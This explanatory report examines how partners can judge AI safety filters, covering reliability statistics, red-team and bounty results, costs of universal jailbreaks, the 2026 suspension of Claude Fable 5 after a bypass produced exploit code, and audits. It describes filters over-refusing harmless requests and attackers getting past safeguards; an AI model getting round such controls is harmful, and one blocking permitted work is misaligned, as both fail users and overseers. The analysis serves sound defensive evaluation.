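Engineers who certify aircraft and railway software met these limits long before anyone sold a language model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They asked what somebody should believe after watching a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing, if that person had no prior opinion about it. On their model, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

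$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If $t$ equals $t_0$, the chance is one half, so a program that has worked perfectly for a year has an even chance of working perfectly for the next year. Someone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

A developer can quickly send a language model 300,000 prompts, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle than it was for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini's other points apply more directly. They insist that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that a product's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Imperial College Healthcare ran into this problem with Azure's filter.

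They also doubt that the earlier evidence still holds after a repair. A fix can introduce a new fault, and developers can be confident that it hasn't only after running the repaired program for a long time. Developers retrain filters often, sometimes in response to a newly discovered attack. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count of clean cases, although a partner might reasonably carry over some confidence if the change was small.

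A developer's record can only partly make up for the shortage of test evidence. If its last eight filters all met their targets, someone who started with no opinion about its methods should, on Littlewood and Strigini's formula, put the chance that the ninth will meet its target at 9 in 10. This is decent evidence, but it will not support a claim of one failure in 100,000.

Stacking several controls helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If each of two filters misses 1% of harmful requests, only 1 in 10,000 will get past both, provided their misses are independent. But experiments with separately written versions of the same program found that combining them improved reliability by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, a harmful request that gets past one filter is probably unusually hard to detect,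 so it is more likely than average to get past the second. A partner should therefore ask for the measured failure rate of the whole stack and be wary of a figure calculated by multiplying the individual rates.

### Harmless requests that a control blocks

A filter that blocks everything has a failure rate of zero if the rate counts only the harmful requests it misses. The prototype that participants attacked in Sharma and colleagues' study was a fairly extreme case, as it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Few partners could sell a product that refuses so many requests.

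A filter's detection rate and false-refusal rate both depend on its threshold, so a partner needs both rates measured at the same setting. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report a high detection rate from a strict setting and a low false-refusal rate from a loose one, even if no single setting achieves both.

When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low false-refusal rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. For example, a service might receive 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will stop 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 blocked requests is dangerous.

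Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. Its filters raised the share of attacks blocked from 14% to 95% on a test set kept out of training, while refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and Anthropic described it as statistically insignificant. The researchers also reported that the increase is more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A company that sells a tutoring app for chemistry students would therefore do better to run its own sample than to rely on the average.

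### When somebody is trying to make it fail

The 3/p rule assumes that test cases and future cases come from the same source. This assumption can fail for a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, because people who want that help choose their requests to defeat the filter, repeat them with changes when they fail, and can tell others when one works. Software that summarises hospital notes doesn't have this problem, because the people who write the notes aren't trying to deceive it.

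Repetition alone does a great deal. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who tries a thousand times. The chance of failure may be even higher in practice, because an attacker learns from each refusal and so the attempts are not independent. Once a method is public, the failure rate for people who copy it may be close to 100%, whatever it was in the developer's test.

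Researchers who study attacks often report how many hours of work it takes to find one that works. They are most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most or all questions in a subject, rather than just one. Hours of work are harder to define than a failure rate and depend on who is attacking, but they are closer to what a partner needs to know about a determined attacker.

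### What published tests have found

In Sharma and colleagues' main experiment, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the strict prototype over two months, and about 183 actively took part. Each had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. At the half-detail standard, none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even with all of their reports combined.

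The experiment was large and the team published its weaknesses. Participants got paid once they reached half the detail, which gave them little reason to go further, and the graders had trouble telling harmless textbook knowledge from useful instructions. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a developer that chose harder questions would have got a better result from the same filter.

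Anthropic then opened the system to the public for a week. Its web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which accompanied the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days. If the attackers' effort was steady, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would then have given the system about a 71% chance of lasting the final two days without such a failure. But four participants got through all eight questions on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

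The demonstration was easier for attackers than real misuse in two ways. They could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged for the week, though it would expect to repair them in normal service. The demonstration also used different questions from the earlier experiment, so its result does not contradict the earlier one. Still, a partner who had taken "thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak" to mean that none existed would have had to reconsider within two weeks.

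A second Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives enough detail to calculate intervals. It compares four filter designs by counting attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The intervals below are 95% Poisson intervals, a standard choice for counts of rare events, calculated from the paper's counts.

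| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 0.050% |

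The final system has the lowest rate, and the paper calls it the most robust of the four, but the intervals overlap too much for the counts alone to establish this. If the final system had been no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious bypasses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow, because the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, and attackers learn as they go, so their attempts are not random draws. Other evidence does favour the new design. The only serious bypass took 30 hours to find, and no participant answered all eight questions.

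The same was true of the two-filter system at first. In 569,000 attempts, no bounty participant found a method that got answers to all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The new design accounts for only a small part of the fall in false refusals that the paper reports, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05% in the final system. The team's own version of the previous design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The saving in computing is clearer. The final system needed about 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation did, which gives a developer less reason to weaken the control.

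Anthropic employees ran both of these studies on Anthropic's own filters. The UK government's AI Security Institute provides broader evidence in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests of more than 30 systems over two years. Its experts found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards they tested. For certain kinds of harmful request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to bypass as another, with the two released six months apart. The report isn't designed to compare named developers, so a partner cannot use it to look up its own supplier.

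In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that the time needed to bypass some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. For a single model, his team needed about 5 hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful content. He attributes the gap to the developers' dedicated work on a narrow set of requests. He also found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, so partners should not assume that a more capable model is safer.

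This unevenness is a problem for most partners. A firm that makes a mental-health chatbot worries about self-harm, not pathogens, but the impressive number in a system card may come from the category the developer worked hardest on. Davies pointed out that a model can look very robust in its system card, and then users quickly post examples of its toxic output.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the most recent comparison that names models. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably bypass the safeguards of four leading models and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed, and the estimates varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. One outside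 team tested every model under the same conditions, so no developer could choose its own test. The results don't cover self-harm, where Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reported a decline the month before.

### From a test result to a claim about safety

Whether $14,000 is a lot depends on who might attack, what they could do with the model's answers, and how quickly the developer would notice. A safety case has to address questions like these. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, and the UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on them for AI in 2024.

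*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines two kinds of argument a developer can make about misuse. The first is that the model is not capable enough to help with serious harm. The second, for a model that is capable enough, is that safeguards stop people from using it that way. Tests of filters matter only to the second argument.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second argument for an imaginary developer. The rest of the safety case has to support its main claim, that the assistant with its safeguards adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm.

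The developer begins by having experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each member has fulfilled after how many hours. It adds time for account bans, which it tests separately because constant bans would interrupt the main test. It then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to turn these hours into an estimate of risk. The central equation is

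$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of harmful requests a person needs answered, $Q$ is the number they can make per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the extra time they spend evading the safeguards. The functions $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ give their chance of success after a given time without and with safeguards, respectively. The formula means that safeguards delay success rather than make it impossible, and that some people will give up before they succeed.

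An example with invented numbers shows how delay reduces expected harm. Suppose 20 people a year attempt some serious harm, and an assistant without safeguards would give each a 10% chance of success after 30 days' work. If half of them would persist for 30 days, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 a year. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, and only one in ten would persist for 90 days, the expected number falls to 20 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2 a year. If 0.05 a year would have succeeded without any AI, the assistant adds 0.15 successes a year with safeguards and 0.95 without them.

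The red team can measure the 60 days, but not how many would-be attackers would persist for 90. If the true share is three in ten, the expected number of successes is 0.6 rather than 0.2. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest conservative guesses, but admit that very conservative ones would raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly. Their outline gives "expert assessment" as the evidence for several of the most important claims, including that the test requests represent what real attackers would ask.

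Their imaginary developer also keeps testing after release, because attackers may find and share a method that the red team missed. It promises to correct the problem within one month of a warning that risk is on course to exceed the limit, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. In one simulation, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was quick enough. That result assumes that attackers need weeks or months of help. If someone could do serious damage within a few days of learning the method, the correction would arrive too late, and Clymer and colleagues don't solve that case. They also expect difficulty when the same harm can be caused in many ways, since no set of test requests is likely to cover them all.

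The argument covers only novices, whom the paper defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result doesn't cover the range from $14,000 to $30,000, which is more than half of a novice's possible budget. Those models may well be impossible to bypass for $30,000 too, but a safety case would need evidence of that.

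*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases more broadly. It argues that work on AI alignment has borrowed the name and basic idea of safety cases from older industries but departed from their established practice, and has paid too little attention to reducing hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies less to Clymer and colleagues' example, which relies on testing for as long as the model is in service, but this means the example also relies on the developer's future conduct. One of its main claims is that the safeguards will stay in place, and the main evidence for this is the developer's own commitment to its procedures. Partners who remember that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development may want stronger assurance.

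Another claim is that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. A developer can check this for its own service, but it may not hold for a partner that has changed the filter's configuration, as Imperial College Healthcare did.

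## Testing by the partners themselves

A partner can test a filter whose settings it has changed, or one it uses on text the developer never tried. The partner chooses the cases and counts the failures itself, so it doesn't have to trust the developer's account of either. Most partners do little of this testing because it takes staff time and skill, and some of it requires the developer's permission.

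### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test is a trial that a buyer runs before putting a product into service. To test a safety control, the partner sends its own requests through its own connection, with the settings it intends to use. This shows whether the control is active, how many of the partner's harmless requests it blocks, and how many harmful requests it lets through. The last count covers only the kinds of harmful requests the partner thought to try. Imperial College Healthcare's trial served as an acceptance test when it showed that Azure's filter was rejecting hospital notes.

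To be 95% confident that its controls mishandle fewer than 1 in 100 conversations about self-harm, a firm with a mental-health chatbot needs 299 test conversations without a failure. If a clinician spends 15 minutes holding and grading each, the test takes about 75 hours, and the firm should repeat it whenever the model or the filter changes. A large bank can afford that. A firm with one part-time clinician will more likely try 30 conversations. If none fail, it can conclude with the same confidence only that its controls mishandle fewer than about 1 in 10.

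The firm could save time by sending single questions, but it would learn less from the results. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model can answer properly at first, then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

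Testing with ordinary requests also shows little about how a model handles deliberate attacks. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under attack than in normal use. The difference matters most for products open to the public, such as the firm's chatbot.

### Attacking the model

A partner can go further and ask for red-team access, preferably before release, when the developer can still fix what the partner finds. The partner needs the developer's permission because trying to draw harmful outputs from a model breaks developers' usage policies, and the legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

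Early access goes mainly to governments and specialists. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that, before releasing the model, the company had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Some large customers get powerful models early through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The financial-technology company FIS has used it to test models against its own systems. Those tests show what a model can do to FIS's software, but give little evidence of whether the safeguards on the public version work.

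The attacks themselves can be cheap. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that failed in FAR.AI's comparison. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each model, combining more than 60 published techniques. A small firm could afford $278, but it would lack FAR.AI's software for combining the techniques and the experts who guide FAR.AI's search. The prices presumably exclude most of the cost of both.

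Developers also collect reports of flaws from outsiders. In a bug bounty, the developer pays people who find ways past its controls. Through a reporting channel, it accepts such findings, usually without payment. Neither requires much from a partner, but a partner learns nothing from them unless the developer publishes the results. A lack of reports may also mean either that the controls are strong or that nobody tried very hard to get past them.

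### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a partner's test led to the withdrawal of a leading model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. The company also set Fable 5's filters to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

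Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through Bedrock. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities (flaws that can let an attacker into a system). In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the model with the White House on Thursday 11 June, according to Politico reporting cited in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. It is unclear whether Amazon began the tests on its own initiative. A Politico source cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share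 the details.

Senior officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told them the problem was limited and specific. The two sides did not agree, and the company says the government then gave it 90 minutes to take the models down.

The formal directive, issued under export-control powers, reached Anthropic on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends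 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Customers had almost no notice. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model replied at 9:58pm, but at 9:59pm the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8 instead. Willison, a software developer, had about an hour's warning because he had read Anthropic's announcement by 9:01pm, but a firm whose engineers had gone home for the weekend had none.

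Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider, before moving to Opus 4.8, whether their promises to customers, restrictions on data or validation procedures required a new review. A hospital that had run an acceptance test only on Fable 5 would have had no results for Opus 4.8. Partners that depend on one model should therefore consider testing a second in advance, which roughly doubles the clinician's 75 hours.

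On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

### How serious each side thought the bypass was

The government's letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics. The government's reasons are known mainly from what unnamed officials told reporters. Officials believed the safeguards might not be strong enough for a model with these abilities, and one called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

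Another reason, according to a Semafor report relayed by Financial Express, was that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method. That would make even a limited bypass more urgent. But it is unclear what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said they had never raised the matter with it.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It ran the same tasks on other models and reported that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that other products didn't already offer.

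Anthropic also objected to the government's standard of recalling a model because of one narrow bypass. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every such bypass, so applying the standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a process set out in law, with clear rules and a basis in technical facts.

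Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, supported Anthropic on the technical question. She said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, and that its contents should never have triggered an export control. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi quotes her at length and harshly criticizes the government's case, but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down.

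Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a control did its stated job with how much harm its failure could add. A control can fail without making anyone more dangerous. The list Anthropic published in July of what Fable 5's filters should block includes exploit development, so the demonstration code looks like a failure of the control, although Anthropic describes the whole episode as routine defensive work. Anthropic's comparison with other models answers the question about added harm.

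In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic had mentioned only that known, minor vulnerabilities were identified. It did not mention the demonstration code until its account of 30 June, perhaps because it was still working out what the government had seen. A bank that relied on the first statement would have had incomplete information for more than two weeks.

Amazon's finding did not contradict Anthropic's main claim, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but officials gave the finding more weight than the thousands of hours of testing that Anthropic cited. The finding deserved to be taken seriously because Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold its models, so it stood to lose from bad news about them, whereas a developer that reports its own success loses nothing. But the finding also had influence because Jassy could reach the White House within a day, while a clinic with the same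 evidence would have had to send it to Anthropic and wait.

### The repair and the new commitments

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to filter out the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it gives little indication of the failure rate against attackers who try something else.

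The repair also made the model less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Within days, users complained about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology. A software firm that had measured false refusals in early June would have needed to measure them again in July.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the suspension is harder to justify.

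Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that push forward capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- It will notify them of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
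- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Downstream partners may benefit from the four commitments, but none requires Anthropic to tell a hospital about a serious bypass or warn it before a suspension.

### A scale for severity

When Amazon's report arrived, neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed way to grade it. Anthropic said the industry had no common standard for the severity of a jailbreak. Officials apparently accepted that the government had none either, according to Politico's reporting, which Компьютерное Обозрение relayed in Ukrainian in *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*.

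In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four properties:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the scores seem to understate the risk, but they may not lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at level 0.

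Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would get a high score for capability. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably also be at level 0. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute and ran the comparison behind this rating. Other companies could check the comparison by giving the same tasks to the same models, if they had Amazon's report.

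A moving baseline makes sense for estimating added harm, but it is less helpful to a bank checking whether a control does what the developer promised, because the same failure scores lower once rival models can do the same thing. Stelling and colleagues had noticed this weakness in safety frameworks, where developers measure their own risk against their competitors'.

By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a similar scale for use across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that version 1.0 grades each of four properties from 0 to 3 and gives the most weight to what an attacker gains. The forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime. Both proposals concern cyberattacks, so a firm worried about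 self-harm could not use either, even once final.

Partners also don't know what the government would now treat as grounds for action. The White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the beginning of August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies don't have to publish the results of these government reviews or say whether they took part.

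### Reporting a bypass, and publishing it

Suppose the mental-health firm finds a way past a model's controls. It will want the developer to fix the problem. It may also want to warn other firms that use the model, but the terms of the reporting channel can prevent it from doing so.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for bypasses involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent, and that OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. It is also unclear whether a participant may tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Each company grades the submissions itself, against criteria that participants cannot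 see.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working bypass before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Security researchers have traditionally agreed to an embargo of a few months before publishing. An NDA with no end date also protects the developer's reputation, and it leaves partners unable to tell how many bypasses people have found or how fast the developer fixed them.

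Anthropic's channel for Fable 5, which it announced along with the model's return, has much more open terms. Anyone can report a cybersecurity bypass without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only cybersecurity and only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because it was under pressure after the suspension, since the weapons bounty, which covers risks at least as grave, is still closed.

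Other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method. SpaceXAI gives an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

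Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, because both look for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Still, they propose a fairly conventional system, in which an independent body would receive reports, grade them consistently, notify every affected developer and let the finder publish after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center, based at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

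### Monitoring that customers can see

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring programme that leaves data in customers' own cloud accounts, opened as a public beta on 23 November 2026. Customers must store their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks.

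When the software finds something, it creates a record called a "Safety Case", which is unrelated to the structured arguments that engineers call safety cases. The record lists the type of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. The customer's security staff look up the transcripts and decide what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the transcripts.

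On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays within its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Support for Microsoft's cloud was planned but not yet available.

Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that customers review the flagged transcripts and tell Anthropic what they found. This partly reverses the usual dependence of customers on the developer, because Anthropic has to take the customer's word for what happened. A bank might be reluctant to give a full account if one of its own employees had misused the model.

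Customers learn more about this control than about most others because they can check whether each alert was justified. They cannot see the misuse that the software missed, but a bank could estimate how much it misses by having its own staff imitate attacks, each spread over several accounts, and counting how many trigger an alert. The bank should get Anthropic's permission first.

Few small firms will be able to do the same. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that a customer that receives the alerts needs staff to handle them. Anthropic designed the programme with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all of the largest US banks, and Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers. Anthropic charges nothing for the monitoring, though customers pay their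 cloud company for the storage. Customers must also be eligible, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form does not guarantee access.

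## Independent audits and certificates

A clinic that can run only 30 test conversations has to rely mostly on someone else's examination of the developer. A published test, such as FAR.AI's, may cover its concern. If none does, the clinic can ask the developer for an independent audit or a certificate. Either one lets one outsider examine the developer closely on behalf of thousands of partners, so its value depends on what the outsider could see and whether it was free to report bad news.

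*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what such an audit should involve. An outside party with deep access to confidential information checks a developer's claims about safety and security, and compares the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards. Several of the more than 40 authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, which would gain work if developers followed the paper's advice.

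### From the contract to the published summary

A developer that wants hospitals to believe its self-harm filter works normally commissions the audit itself. According to Brundage and colleagues, at the end of 2025 developers and evaluators were negotiating each contract separately and in confidence, and developers had substantial influence over the timing and scope of the audit and over what the evaluators could publish. Some developers' reports mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

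The contract sets the audit's scope, and a poorly chosen scope can make an audit misleading even if every finding is true. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part. An auditor might test the developer's best-known product when the hospital's supplier uses a smaller, cheaper model, or test the filter at a different threshold from the one in service. A model that refuses a request in a chat may still do harm as an agent that makes many tool calls. A developer can also protect its public service well but guard its weights so badly that a thief could steal them and run the model with no filter.

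An audit's scope may also exclude self-harm. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that various standards cover. They found that two state laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, leave out harms such as self-harm and emotional dependence, and that developers' own policies cover them only partly. Even an excellent audit against those laws could therefore cover nothing that a mental-health firm wants to know.

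Next, the auditor needs enough access to send requests through the model with the filter on and again with it off, because otherwise it can't tell how much the filter adds. It also needs the developer's own test results, incident reports and records of decisions, and interviews with the staff who can explain them. Developers reasonably worry about leaks, so they may lend the auditor a monitored computer or insist that it work in their offices. If a developer withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count this against the developer, as financial auditors do.

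The auditor should choose its own tests and write down in advance what will count as a pass. A developer that has agreed to this cannot run a check five times and report only the one it passed. The auditor should also keep its questions secret, since the developer could otherwise train the model on them. In practice, evaluators have rarely had more than a few weeks and have sometimes had only days. They have also faced tight limits on how many requests they could send, and some developers updated the model partway through, which invalidated the earlier results.

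Before the auditor finishes, the developer can correct factual errors in the draft and supply evidence that the auditor missed, but it should not be able to bargain over the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record each of the developer's objections and how they handled it, and to send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

The full audit report gives the scope and any exclusions, the conclusions with the auditor's reservations, the reasoning behind them and recommendations for repairs. The developer's board and senior executives receive all of it, and sometimes a regulator does too. A partner such as a hospital would usually get a public summary, which the developer writes and the auditor confirms as fair. Partners should read the exclusions first, because the auditor's agreement that the risk is low is of little use to a mental-health firm if the audit excluded self-harm.

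### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report no serious problems and yet deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. A level describes the auditor's confidence in its conclusion, so a high-level audit could still conclude that a developer's controls are bad.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor examines | What it still takes on trust | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
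|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, with some view of their inner workings; incident and decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
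| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and all relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, after heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including hardware, with unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or has broken well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, after heavy investment |

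The biggest difference between the lower and higher levels is whether the auditor could detect deliberate deception. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor may find mistakes and sloppiness but is unlikely to find deception. If a developer gave an AAL-1 auditor a stricter filter than its customers get, the auditor would probably not notice. An AAL-2 auditor would have a better chance of noticing because it would compare the system it tested with the one in service.

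Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions for AAL-1 and AAL-2 that show how modest these lower levels are, and neither includes a failure rate. At AAL-1, an auditor might write that in three weeks of testing it found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, an auditor might write that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

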